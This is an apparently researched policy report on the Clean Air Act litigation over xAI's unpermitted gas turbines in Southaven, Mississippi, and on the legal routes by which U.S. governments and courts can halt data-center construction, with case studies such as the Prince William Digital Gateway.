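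The permit took about six months after xAI applied. If the company had applied in June 2024 and waited for the permit, it could have expected to start its turbines around the end of that year. At Thomas's estimate of $10–12 million per megawatt per year, six months of operation at 100 megawatts is worth $500–600 million. Colossus 1 may have earned much less, since xAI built it largely to train its own models. But the department imposed no penalty to offset the gain. In July 2025 the NAACP cited a reported remark by an xAI representative that the company was "copying and pasting" its first data center at the second. The next month xAI began installing turbines without permits in Southaven.

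## xAI's turbines in Southaven and the federal lawsuit

Colossus 2 is in Tennessee, but the gas turbines that supply it are about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. They therefore fell under Mississippi's environmental agency, MDEQ, instead of the county health department that was then dealing with Colossus 1. By July 2026 xAI had 69 turbines in Southaven without air permits, nearly twice the highest count in Memphis. In October, while xAI was still relying on most of these turbines, a federal judge ruled that they did not qualify for the mobile-source exemption.

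### A power plant across the state line

xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech bought the site in July 2025, the month in which the NAACP appealed against the Memphis permit. MDEQ accepted the mobile-source exemption on July 29 in a letter of two paragraphs, according to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). By August 1, three days later, the first three turbines had arrived. Whatever xAI's reasons for choosing Mississippi, a permit application could not have moved at that speed.

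The exemption covered only portable turbines that would leave within 12 months. In its complaint, the NAACP argues that xAI built for the long term, citing concrete pads under the turbines, at least ten transformers, gas and water lines, and two buildings that probably house switches. But xAI was planning a permanent plant at the same address and could reuse the pads and pipes, so they may be long-term even if the turbines are temporary. The exhaust stacks on the smaller turbines are stronger evidence against portability because they are at least as tall as a three-story building.

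xAI's consultant reported the first 27 turbines to the state. The next counts come from the NAACP's lawyers, who used satellite images and found six more by mid-April. Hardiman (2026), in *SpaceX adds more turbines as court fight continues*, reported their claim in June that the company had added another 24. The highest figure, 69, is the number that xAI has agreed with the state to retire, according to Hardiman (2026), in *SpaceXAI agrees to emissions monitoring for MS power plant*.

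| Date | Turbines without permits | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| August 1, 2025 | 3 | xAI's consultant |
| October 31, 2025 | 18, at least nine of them running | Aerial and thermal photographs |
| January 3, 2026 | 27 | Aerial photographs |
| April 14, 2026 | 33 | Satellite image |
| June 11, 2026 | 57 | Court filing by the NAACP's lawyers |
| July 31, 2026 | 69 | Removal agreement with the state |
| October 12, 2026 | About 58 | xAI's statement that it had removed "nearly a dozen" |

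Forty-two of the 69 turbines arrived after the NAACP gave notice that it would sue, so the threat did not visibly slow the expansion.

The six new turbines were also dirtier than the average of the old ones. The NAACP's expert estimated that the plant could emit 1,733 tons of nitrogen oxides a year with 27 turbines and 2,508 tons with 33, so the additions account for about 129 tons each, compared with an average of about 64 for the first 27. The next-largest industrial source in the Memphis area emitted 743 tons in the most recent reporting year. By October the plant's alleged emissions had passed 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and reached 47 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

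### The NAACP's case

The NAACP and its Mississippi conference sent their notice of intent to sue on February 13, 2026, and filed *NAACP v. X.AI Corp.* in federal court in northern Mississippi on April 14. They are asking the court to declare that xAI and MZX Tech broke the Clean Air Act, to stop the turbines until they have permits, to require pollution controls and to impose penalties.

Two of the NAACP's claims concern missing permits: Mississippi's ordinary construction permit and the PSD permit. Only the PSD claim depends on how much the turbines emit, so the NAACP could lose that claim and still win on the construction permit.

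xAI answered that MDEQ had approved the turbines and that state air rules allowed them, according to Hardiman, in *SpaceX says Mississippi regulators approved turbines*. Mississippi supported the company and called the suit a threat to its ability to regulate the state's environment, as Hardiman, in *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk's Southaven turbines*, reported. There is a fair point in this. xAI asked the responsible agency before it installed anything and got a written answer. If a private group can overturn that answer, such assurances are worth much less to every company that relies on them. But Congress made state plans enforceable in federal court partly so that a state couldn't waive them for a company it wanted to attract. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) calls citizen suits "often a last resort" when regulators fail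 to act.

On May 6, three weeks after suing, the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the turbines. The plaintiffs say the turbines together could power a city, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* (2026).

### The Justice Department's attempt to end the case

On June 15 the Justice Department asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then to have it dismissed "with prejudice", which would bar the NAACP from suing again on the same claims. The United States had never before intervened in a citizen suit against a private defendant to argue that the court must dismiss it, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*.

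The Clean Air Act gives the government a right to intervene in a citizen suit at any time. The Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) argues that this includes a right to end the suit. It relies on Article II of the Constitution, which gives executive power to the president, and argues that this power includes both enforcing federal law and deciding when not to enforce it. Any penalties from xAI would go to the US Treasury, so on this view the NAACP is seeking money on the government's behalf after the government has decided not to seek it.

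The government also has a practical concern that an administration can't consistently weigh pollution against other national needs, as it must, if private groups can sue whenever it declines to act.

The text of the Clean Air Act makes the government's reading difficult. The Act bars most citizen suits over a violation once the government has gone to court over it, but the government had filed no such case against xAI, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*. The Act also has no provision letting the government dismiss a citizen suit over the plaintiff's objection. Congress expressly granted that power in the False Claims Act, under which private people sue over fraud against the government.

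The constitutional argument is also strongest against the request for penalties. A resident who asks a court to stop pollution from reaching her home is protecting her own interests, much as she would in an ordinary nuisance suit. Even if the government won on penalties, the request for an injunction might survive.

The NAACP also made the narrower objection that the Act gives the right to intervene to the EPA administrator, but the Justice Department filed the motion. In July the department told the court that Administrator Lee Zeldin supported the motion, according to E&E News' *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*.

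### The October rulings

The court set a hearing for August 24. That hearing can't have settled the request for an injunction, because an injunction hearing was still "looming" when the government appealed on September 18, according to an xAI brief quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). Judge Debra M. Brown had said she intended to deny intervention and continue with the case in October, but she had not issued a written order. The government treated the delay as a refusal and asked the Fifth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, to pause the case, but the Fifth Circuit declined.

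In her written order of October 19, Brown allowed the EPA administrator to intervene after all, but held that the Act gave the government no power to dismiss the suit on its own. The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) reports that she also found the September appeal premature. To take part, the government had to file a formal pleading by October 23.

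The government used that pleading to make a claim against the NAACP. It asked Brown to declare that the right to intervene includes a right to dismiss, and that the suit cannot continue over the government's objection (Bot Mutiny, *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines*, 2026). Moltzen's headline, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026), is accurate but makes the filing sound like more of an escalation than it was. The court had required a pleading, and the government mostly repeated what Brown had rejected four days earlier.

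On October 30 Brown denied xAI's own motion to dismiss. *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes her as writing that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources' under Mississippi's SIP" (state implementation plan). She found that MDEQ had "fairly notified" xAI of its position but that this did not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

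xAI had also argued that citizen suits under the Act are unconstitutional. Brown replied that the plaintiffs sue in their own name and seek penalties that redress harm to themselves, so "they are not exercising the federal government's executive power." Her reasoning follows the Supreme Court's decision in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000). The Court held there that a penalty can help the neighbors of a polluter even though the Treasury keeps the money, because it discourages further violations. The government's claim is slightly different from xAI's, since it accepts that citizen suits can exist and objects only to those it opposes. Brown's answer to xAI still suggests how she would rule on it.

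The October 30 decision removes xAI's main defense but does not find that the company broke the law. The rest of the liability case looks easier to prove, because xAI has no air permit for these turbines and its estimated emissions are many times the threshold for a major source. The district judge's ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and the Fifth Circuit could reverse it. But other developers who rely on a state agency's letter now have good reason to doubt that it protects them. Greenberg Traurig had predicted that a ruling for the plaintiffs would confirm that a state's approval does not necessarily rule out private enforcement.

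### The unresolved request for an injunction

To decide on the injunction, the court has to compare the harm from running the turbines with the harm from stopping them. xAI and the government say stopping them would affect the armed forces. Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, stated in June that the government version of Grok "provides critical support" to the military, which had used it in recent attacks on Iran. Stanley said the military would be less able to carry out its mission if xAI couldn't keep improving Grok.

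In its October brief, xAI told the Fifth Circuit that the military relies on Grok "for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict" and that under an injunction Grok "would effectively cease to function". The company predicted billions of dollars in losses. It added that the Southaven facilities also support Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, so a shutdown could affect the customers of three leading AI developers.

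Stanley's statement and xAI's brief describe different harms. Stanley was concerned about hindering improvements to Grok, which would hurt the military gradually. xAI claimed that the existing model would stop working. xAI's claim is harder to accept without more evidence, because the company also has Colossus 1, with its own permitted turbines and grid power. Running a model for one customer takes far less computing power than serving the public and training new models, so xAI could presumably give the military priority on its remaining capacity.

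Courts do give military needs considerable weight when deciding on injunctions. The test that the NAACP cites comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on the Navy's sonar training because it found that the need for realistic training outweighed possible harm to whales and other marine mammals. But the Navy was defending its own exercises, while xAI is a supplier that chose to depend on unpermitted turbines and kept adding them after the NAACP warned it.

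Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, wrote that xAI's $20 billion investment in the state's data centers would create thousands of jobs and keep electricity rates from rising for other customers, Our Tupelo reported. A shutdown, he wrote, would cause an "immediate and substantial disruption to the state's economy." But the investment could go ahead without the turbines, because xAI is building a permitted plant on the same site. An injunction would therefore probably delay these benefits more than cancel them, though a delay would still be expensive for workers and suppliers who depend on the current schedule.

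The residents' claims are mainly about health. In Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI's Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*, Krystal Polk, who has asthma, said she had emptied her family's home across the street from the plant and given up her plan to retire there. The NAACP describes a couple about five and a half miles away who use their garden less and have discussed moving. One of them has been hospitalized with breathing problems. The group also notes that Black residents make up about 39% of Southaven's population and more than half of neighboring Horn Lake's.

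These accounts show that people have changed their lives because of the turbines, but not that the turbines have made anyone ill. It is usually impossible to prove that pollutants spread across a metropolitan area made a particular person ill. The NAACP relies instead on expert evidence that any added exposure raises the risk of heart and lung disease. xAI replies that the area officially meets the federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles, and that monitoring and modeling show its turbines have caused no violation. Both sides could be right, because pollution below a federal standard can still do some harm.

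MZX Tech's own modeling gives the NAACP some support. The company projected that the permanent plant, which would emit less than a quarter as much as the first 27 turbines, would have effects above the "significant impact levels" as far as 20 kilometers away. Regulators use these levels to decide whether a pollutant needs more detailed modeling, and a plant below them normally needs no further analysis. Exceeding them does not prove harm, but the result makes it difficult to argue that the larger emissions of the temporary turbines had only a local effect.

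Brown could stop only some of the turbines. Of the original 27, the 13 without catalysts provided 63% of the capacity but probably emitted about 96% of the nitrogen oxides. Stopping only those 13 would have removed most of the smog-forming pollution and left 182 megawatts running. She could also set dates for a gradual shutdown or protect the capacity that the military uses.

The NAACP's request appears to be still pending in early December, seven months after the group made it. Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, listed no decision in its updates through October 30. The losing side can appeal immediately, which is unusual for a ruling in the middle of a case. The delay favors xAI because the company needs the temporary turbines only until its permanent plant is ready.

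### The permanent plant and the removal agreement

MZX Tech applied for a permit for the permanent plant on August 22, 2025, three weeks after the first temporary turbines arrived. The state held a public hearing in Southaven on February 17, 2026. On March 10, the Mississippi Environmental Quality Permit Board voted unanimously to let the company install 41 turbines to replace the 27 then on the site, according to the Mississippi Free Press. In a statement the same day, the NAACP (2026) accused regulators of ignoring public opposition and the agency's own policies.

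The permit took less than seven months from application to issue, which is quick for a major source. xAI told the court that it would finish the permanent plant in early 2027. By then, the temporary turbines will have supplied power for about a year and a half, and the wait for a permit explains less than half of that time. Even with an immediate permit, xAI would still have had to build the permanent plant before getting power from it.

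Under Mississippi's rules, a company that receives a permit remains liable for any equipment it built or ran illegally beforehand. The Southaven permit also covers a different set of turbines, so it did not approve the 42 temporary ones that arrived after February.

In July xAI agreed with the state to retire all 69 temporary turbines and monitor the plant's emissions. A state administrative order sets a retirement schedule for each turbine, and xAI describes the order as enforceable. Hardiman reported the agreement on July 31, the day before the first three turbines completed 12 months on the site. The state's exemption was based on turbines staying no longer than 12 months, so MDEQ needed another arrangement to avoid ordering an immediate shutdown.

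The first 18 turbines were all on the site by October 31, 2025. xAI had removed only "nearly a dozen" turbines by October 12, 2026, so at least six of the 18 were close to or past the 12-month limit, even if xAI removed the oldest first.

The agreement gives residents a commitment to remove the turbines, which the lawsuit has not yet delivered, but it lets xAI keep many of them running in the meantime. Because the agreement is an administrative order and not a court case, it doesn't block the citizen suit. Once the last turbine leaves, however, an injunction will have nothing to stop. That happened in Memphis, where the company removed its temporary turbines before the county board heard the appeal. The claim for penalties should survive, since a company generally can't escape liability for past violations by stopping after it is sued.

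Objectors challenged the permit for the permanent plant, and the board held an evidentiary hearing on November 9 and 10. The board upheld the permit, according to *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026). xAI therefore still has the approval it needs to replace the temporary turbines, regardless of the outcome of the federal case.

### What the penalties could cost

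The Clean Air Act's maximum penalty of $124,426 a day applies to each violation, so the total depends on how violations are counted, which the court has not decided. A PSD permit covers a whole facility, which suggests a single violation. Mississippi's construction permit applies to any "building, structure, facility, or installation" that emits regulated pollution, and the NAACP could argue that every turbine is a separate installation. The table below gives the maximum for a full year under different ways of counting.

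| Way of counting | Violations | Maximum per year | Share of $20 billion investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missing permit for the whole plant | 1 | $45 million | 0.2% |
| Two missing permits for the whole plant | 2 | $91 million | 0.5% |
| One missing permit for each of 27 turbines | 27 | $1.2 billion | 6% |
| One missing permit for each of 69 turbines | 69 | $3.1 billion | 16% |

The last row overstates what xAI could owe for its first year because many of the 69 turbines arrived late in that year. The maximum penalty for a single violation that began on August 1, 2025 would have reached about $61 million by December 5, 2026.

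Judges rarely impose the maximum penalty. Under the Act, they must consider, among other things, the company's good faith, the seriousness and length of the violation, and what the company gained by not complying. MDEQ's letter should help xAI show good faith, at least for the turbines it installed before the NAACP's notice. The company's gain counts heavily against it. At Thomas's estimate of AI data-center revenue, 495 megawatts would bring in $5–6 billion a year, so even the $1.2 billion maximum for 27 violations would be only a fifth to a quarter of that.

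A single penalty for the whole plant would add little to the project's cost. If the court penalized each turbine separately, the next developer would have a financial reason to wait for a permit, particularly if it planned to install dozens of turbines.

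## How fast an approval can be taken back

xAI had no air permits for its Southaven turbines, so nobody needed to withdraw one. Most data centers under construction do have their permits. Stopping such a project is harder than refusing it at the start.

Developers do challenge refusals in court, as two companies did in December 2026 when they sued Loudoun County, Virginia, for denying two data center-related applications (Key, 2026, *Two companies sue Loudoun County over denied data center and substation applications*). The county can wait for the rulings, whereas a county that withdraws an approval has to stop crews who are already at work and may owe damages if a court later rules against it.

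### When the right to build vests

A vested right protects a developer against later changes in the rules. Without one, a developer with a half-finished building might have to stop work if the council rezoned the land. In most states, the right vests once the developer has a valid permit and has spent a substantial amount in good-faith reliance on it.

Some courts apply this rule strictly. In *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976), a developer had spent more than $2 million preparing a site but didn't yet have building permits. California's supreme court held that it had no vested right to build. California has since let developers avoid this risk by signing agreements with a city or county that freeze the rules for a project.

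Other states can protect developers much earlier, before they have built anything. In Washington State, a project is subject to the zoning rules in force on the day the developer files a complete building permit application. Texas generally applies the rules in force on the date of a project's first permit application to the whole project.

Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, defines vesting by statute. A developer's rights vest when the developer has a "significant affirmative governmental act" that allows a specific project and remains in effect, relies on that act in good faith, and takes on extensive obligations or substantial expenses in pursuing the project. A rezoning for a specific use, a special use permit with conditions, or an approved site plan can qualify as such an act. Rights can therefore vest before the county issues a building permit.

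An AI developer can easily prove substantial spending. Epoch AI puts the typical cost at $30 billion per gigawatt, so a one-gigawatt project built over two years costs an average of about $41 million a day, although much of that pays for chips that arrive late in construction. Disputes are more likely to be about whether the approval was valid and whether the developer acted in good faith. A company that rushes to pour concrete after learning of a coming rule change or a lawsuit has a weaker claim.

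Vested rights also cover only what the government has approved, so it may still be able to refuse a later phase of a campus. New York used this distinction in July 2026, when an executive order directed the state's environmental agency to suspend certain permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. DWT's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) explains that the order can affect approvals that were pending or incomplete on July 14. Because the order targets unfinished applications, it avoids most arguments about vested rights.

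A developer with vested rights still has to follow safety codes and the conditions of its permits. A permit that was invalid from the start usually creates no vested right. New York City mistakenly approved a 31-story apartment building on a site where the limit was 19 stories. The state's highest court ruled for the city in *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988), and the top 12 floors eventually came down.

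### Hearings, promises and compensation

A permit that a developer already holds can count as property under the Constitution's due process clauses, so the government normally has to give notice of its reasons and a chance to respond before taking the permit away. This adds weeks or months. But if there is an immediate danger, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), the US Supreme Court accepted this procedure for orders that halted dangerous mining.

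A developer may also argue estoppel, a doctrine that prevents someone from going back on an assurance after another person has relied on it. Courts rarely apply it to governments, because one official's mistake could then override a zoning law. The Parkview developer made this argument and lost. Virginia has a statute that offers narrower protection. After 60 days, a zoning official generally can't reverse a written decision if someone has materially changed position in good faith reliance on it, unless there was fraud or official misconduct.

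Compensation is the largest financial risk for a local government that halts a project. If the developer has broken its permit conditions or never had a valid permit, the halt doesn't take anything the developer had a right to keep. But if a county stops a lawful project, the developer can claim that the county has taken its property. In *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a government can owe compensation even when the taking turns out to be temporary.

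Courts usually base compensation on the value of the property and don't award all the profits an AI company hoped to earn. But a claim over a campus worth billions of dollars could still exceed a rural county's annual budget. Saline Township gave up its zoning case partly out of fear of damages, before the developer had built anything.

### Stop-work and emergency orders

A stop-work order is the quickest way to halt construction. Most American building codes follow a model, the International Building Code, which lets a building official stop work that is dangerous or violates the code. Zoning officials and state environmental agencies often have similar powers. Once the owner receives the order, the work it names must stop immediately. In July 2026, for example, Georgia's Environmental Protection Division told the builders of a data center in metropolitan Atlanta to stop immediately and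 explain why they had started without permits, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta data center didn’t have permits to start construction* (2026).

The developer can appeal, usually to a local board and then to a court. In many places work must stay stopped during the appeal, but in Virginia appealing a zoning official's order normally suspends it, unless the official certifies that waiting would put life or property in imminent peril. Most developers would rather correct the fault or get the missing permit, since the official then has to let work resume.

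Stop-work orders often cover only part of a site. Vineland, New Jersey, issued two against a 300-megawatt data center because it believed the developers had begun installing a liquefied natural gas tank and fuel cells without approval. The orders did not cover the rest of the site, according to WHYY's *City of Vineland, N.J. issues stop-work order to parts of data center*. MyChesCo's *East Whiteland Halts Data Center Work Over Water Approval* reported that an order in East Whiteland, Pennsylvania, applied to a single permit and that the township's documents did not mention a halt to the whole development.

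Weld County, Colorado, issued "numerous" stop-work orders against the company Global AI, which needed more permits for a data center. But the company had bought an established industrial site with an approved site plan and building permits. "You’re allowed to do a lot on a building you already have," the county's planning manager, Angela Snyder, told The Collegian. A developer that reuses an existing building, as xAI did for Colossus 1, can therefore be harder to stop than one that builds on farmland.

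Local health and fire officials can also issue emergency orders, sometimes within hours, if they have evidence of an immediate danger such as a fuel leak or a battery fire. The EPA needs similar evidence to use its emergency power over air pollution. An appeal usually doesn't suspend the order, but the order should end when the danger does. An emergency order can force everyone to leave an operating data center, but fears about AI or the site's electricity use would not justify one.

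### Revoking a permit or refusing the next one

Under the International Building Code, an official can suspend or revoke a building permit that was issued in error, on the basis of wrong information or in breach of the law, but a change of political opinion is not a listed ground. The notice, hearing and decision in a contested revocation can easily take one to six months. The developer can then appeal, and local law determines whether it may keep building during the appeal.

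A revocation also needs enforcement. In Belgium, for example, Google won a permit in 2024 for three air-cooled data centers at Farciennes. It later got an amended permit to merge two of them into a larger building cooled with river water. Wallonia's planning minister overturned the amended permit in August 2026 because of the project's water demand and the risk of drought. Google appealed and continued to build (Lutz, 2026, *Google paused data centers in Belgium and Virginia in the same week*).

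Work did not stop until November 26, about three months later, when inspectors sent some 300 workers home. Greenpeace had given the authorities satellite images of the continuing construction. Google maintains that its original permit is still valid, and a court will hear the case in the new year. If Google is right, the revocation may only force it to return to the air-cooled design.

Refusing a certificate of occupancy takes effect at once. The official can refuse only if the building has failed an inspection or a condition hasn't been met, and a court can order the certificate issued if the building complies. During an appeal, the developer can usually continue construction and repairs but can't open the building. The developer has already spent most of the money by this stage, so the threat of refusal is a strong reason to fix a defect. On a large campus, though, each building may have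 its own certificate, so finished buildings can operate while the developer disputes a refusal for the next one.

Regulators can refuse to renew an air operating permit, but they may have to wait years for the chance. The federal permit for a major source lasts up to five years. A plant that applies for renewal on time can generally keep running until the agency decides, and sometimes long after. In June 2022 New York refused to renew the air permit of Greenidge Generation, a gas plant that powers its own bitcoin mine. The company appealed and kept operating. In November 2024 a state judge annulled the refusal and sent the matter back to the agency.

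### Court orders during a lawsuit

The quickest court order is a temporary restraining order, which can take effect within days and keeps things as they are until the judge hears more evidence. A preliminary injunction usually takes longer to obtain. The developer can appeal an injunction, but work remains stopped unless a court suspends the injunction.

In May 2026 a Minnesota judge granted a restraining order against Project Skyway, a planned Google data center near Rochester, after the Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy argued that the environmental review was inadequate. The order barred the developer, Ryan Companies, from starting or continuing construction until the court could hear the case (MPR News, 2026). Work on the $1 billion project had been due to begin in July, according to ENR's *Judge's Order Halts Google Data Center Project in Minnesota*. The timing helped the objectors,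 because the judge did not have to stop construction that was fully under way.

Local governments can seek these orders too. Stafford County, Virginia, won an emergency injunction in June 2025 against tree cutting on land where a developer planned a large data center. Potomac Local News' *County Slaps Brakes on Timbering Near Proposed Data Center Site* reported that the zoning prohibited commercial timbering there. The county also relied on the developer's earlier promise to preserve trees.

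Judges prefer the narrowest order that will prevent the harm. When opponents of a Wegmans distribution center in Virginia appealed its water permit, they asked the courts to halt nearly all construction on the site. The Virginia courts refused because the opponents hadn't shown that the usual remedy, suspending the permit itself, would be inadequate. A data center's opponents would face the same difficulty if they challenged one environmental permit to try to stop construction of the whole campus.

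Plaintiffs may also have to post a bond to cover the developer's losses if the injunction turns out to have been wrongly granted. Judges often set a low bond for environmental groups, but plaintiffs trying to stop a gigawatt campus might be unable to afford a high one. Courts can also take months to rule on a request. The NAACP's request to stop xAI's turbines, described in *NAACP Urges Miss. Judge To Turn Off XAI Gas Turbines* (Lotshaw, 2026), was apparently still undecided seven months later.

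### The Prince William Digital Gateway

The largest data center project that an American court has undone was in Prince William County, Virginia, beside the Manassas battlefield. The developers QTS and Compass wanted to build up to 37 data centers totaling about 22 million square feet. The county changed its long-term plan in November 2022 to allow them, and the developers then applied to rezone about 1,760 acres of mostly agricultural land.

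The county's planning commission and its professional staff both recommended rejecting the three rezonings. The supervisors opened their hearing on December 12, 2023, at a meeting that lasted 27 hours and included more than 17 hours of public comment. The next day they approved the rezonings 4–3, with one abstention.

The project failed because a required newspaper advertisement never ran. State law required two advertisements at least six days apart, and a county ordinance required at least five days between the second one and the hearing. The county planned to run them in *The Washington Post* on November 28 and December 5. The newspaper asked the board's clerk to confirm the order by the next afternoon, but the clerk didn't reply, so the first advertisement wasn't published, according to the appeals court's opinion, *Board of County Supervisors of Prince William County, Virginia v. Oak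 Valley* (Raphael, 2026).

The county ran advertisements on December 2, 5 and 9 instead. No pair met both rules. The first two were only three days apart. The first and last were a week apart, but the last appeared three days before the hearing. The public also couldn't examine the proposed ordinances until December 7, although the advertisements were supposed to tell people where to read them.

The supervisors knew about the problem. A lawyer for some residents had written to them the day before the hearing, and Supervisor Robert Weir moved to postpone it until the county had given proper notice. His motion failed 5–3. A newly elected board was due to take office in January, so the developers might have lost their majority if the vote had been delayed.

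Two groups of residents sued within the 30 days Virginia allows for challenges over notice, and their cases went to different judges. One judge dismissed the first group's suit after a hearing in October 2024, accepting that the newspaper was to blame, which would have excused the county. The other judge, Kimberly Irving, held a five-day trial in June 2025 and found the clerk at fault. In August she declared the rezonings void from the beginning.

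The developers appealed, and on October 28 the Court of Appeals suspended Irving's ruling. WTOP's *Digital Gateway data center builders barred from beginning construction* reports that the court partly reversed itself on November 17 and again prohibited construction and clearing while the appeal continued. Before that order, Mac Haddow, president of the homeowners' association that had sued, had worried that the developers would start building as a "pressure tactic".

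On March 31, 2026, the Court of Appeals unanimously upheld Irving's decision. It rejected the argument that the residents couldn't complain because they had known about the hearing and spoken at it. Raphael reasoned that public advertising protects the whole community, so one person's knowledge doesn't excuse the failure to inform everyone else. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the court kept the ban on construction in place during any further appeal.

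The missing documents were a more serious fault than the dates of the three advertisements, because residents had only five days to read proposals that would transform the area. The dates alone may look like an excessive reason to cancel a project of this size, especially after 17 hours of comment, and the state legislature has since dropped the six-day rule, as Williams Mullen's *Digital Gateway in Jeopardy* (2026) notes. The missing documents would probably have invalidated the rezonings even under the new law.

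The county and Compass withdrew from the case in April. QTS continued alone until July 2, when it dropped its appeal to the state supreme court and ended the project, according to Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026). That was about two and a half years after the vote and five years after the county began changing its plan. News From The States reported that the county had approved $1.6 million in legal expenses by the end of March.

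The courts left the 2022 change to the county's plan in place, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026). A developer could therefore apply for new rezonings, though it would have to persuade a different board.

The rezonings had stood for 20 months when Irving ruled, longer than the fastest AI developers can take to get a site from empty land to first operation. If QTS and Compass had built that quickly, Irving would have faced a much harder decision about buildings already in use. The companies would still have had a weak claim to vested rights, because Virginia's statute requires a government act that "remains in effect".

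### Data centers stopped after work began

Google's campus in Botetourt County, Virginia, shows that an annulment can also come quickly. On June 24, 2025, after more than an hour in closed session, the county's supervisors added a performance agreement for the project, code-named Raspberry, to their agenda and approved it 5–0 without discussion. Google had a permit to begin grading by early September 2026, according to Verrelli (2026) in *Roanoke Valley Field Notes*.

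Robert Dallas, who owns adjoining land, sued over the closed session. Adams (2026), in *Botetourt County landowner sues county over how it made its deal*, reported the suit on November 3. Judge Michael Doucette ruled for Dallas 20 days later and ordered construction to stop, according to Graham (2026), in *Judge orders halt to construction on Google data center in Botetourt County*. Doucette found that the supervisors had broken Virginia's open-government law by reaching their decision in private.

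Accounts differ on what the ruling voided. All Virginia News' *Botetourt board closed session on Greenfield land, secret businesses before deal vote* (2026) reported that Doucette voided what the board did about the project that day, while Lutz wrote that Doucette voided the county's actions since then. If Lutz is right, Google may have to get later county approvals again. Either way, the county can hold the new public hearing that Doucette ordered and approve the agreement properly, so the halt may be short if the supervisors still support the project.

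Virginia's 30-day limit for challenges over zoning notices would not have protected Google, because Dallas sued under a different law more than a year after the vote. A developer can't assume an approval is safe once one deadline has passed.

Few governments or courts have stopped a large data center after construction began, and most of the known cases are from 2026. The halts at Botetourt and Farciennes were less than two weeks old in early December. It is unclear how long the affected work stayed stopped in Georgia, Vineland and Weld County. No American authority appears to have permanently shut down a large operating AI data center.

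### Stopping a half-built campus

Suppose a county wants to stop a one-gigawatt campus tomorrow. Two of its eight equal buildings are finished and running, two are under construction, and four have no building permits yet. The rezoning is three years old, the approved site plan covers all eight buildings, and the developer has followed every condition.

A county can send inspectors within a day. If they find a violation, they can stop the work it affects, and if they find an immediate danger, they can order people to leave. If they find neither, the county has no lawful way to halt construction that quickly. Its elected board may not be able to meet in time, because open-meeting laws usually require public notice. A stop-work order without grounds could last only until the developer got a court to lift it, and might expose the county to damages.

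The county could adopt a moratorium on new applications within a month. In California, this might block the four buildings without permits, which make up half the campus's planned capacity, unless the developer had an agreement exempting the project from later rule changes. In Virginia, the approved site plan would probably protect all eight buildings if the developer had spent heavily in reliance on it. The county could also begin to revoke any permit issued in error, or seek an injunction if it discovered a zoning violation. Work on the two permitted buildings would probably continue in the meantime.

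A year is enough time for the county to revoke the approval and defend that decision in a first appeal. It could also rezone neighboring land to prevent expansion and refuse certificates of occupancy to buildings that fail inspection. But if the developer keeps complying, the county may have to buy the property to stop the project, either by negotiation or through eminent domain. At Epoch AI's typical cost, the four buildings finished or under way would total up to $15 billion, including their chips. Few counties could afford even the land and buildings.

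The developer may not need a full year to finish. Epoch AI's range of 1 to 3.6 years for a gigawatt implies about six months to two years for the remaining half. The table compares how long each way of stopping a project takes against a two-year construction period. The times for restraining orders and revocations are rough estimates, and those for annulments come from the two Virginia cases.

| Route | Who decides | Time to take effect | Share of a two-year build | During the developer's appeal |
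|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-work order | Building or zoning official, or state agency | Same day | Under 1% | Cited work usually stays stopped; other work continues |
| Emergency health or fire order | Health or fire official | Hours | Under 1% | Site or affected part stays closed |
| Temporary restraining order | Judge | Days | About 1% | Work stays stopped |
| Preliminary injunction | Judge | Weeks to seven months or more | 4% to 29% or more | Work stays stopped unless a court suspends the order |
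| Permit revocation | Official or board that issued the permit | One to six months | 4–25% | Depends on local law |
| Annulment of a county's approval | Court | 20 days from the first report of the suit in Botetourt; 20 months from the vote for Digital Gateway | 3–83% | Court decides; Digital Gateway stayed blocked for most of the appeal |
| Refusal of a certificate of occupancy | Building official | At once, but only when a building is finished | Up to 100% | Building stays closed; construction can continue |
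| Refusal to renew an air operating permit | State or local air agency | Usually five years or more after the permit begins | Over 100% | Plant usually keeps running |

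## When higher governments overrule local decisions

A county's power over land comes from the state, and the state can take it back. Lawyers call it preemption when a higher level of government displaces the power of a lower one. Since 2025, some states have barred localities from refusing data centers, while others have tried to block all approvals. The federal government has much less control over private land and has mostly tried to speed up its own permits.

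### States that remove local power

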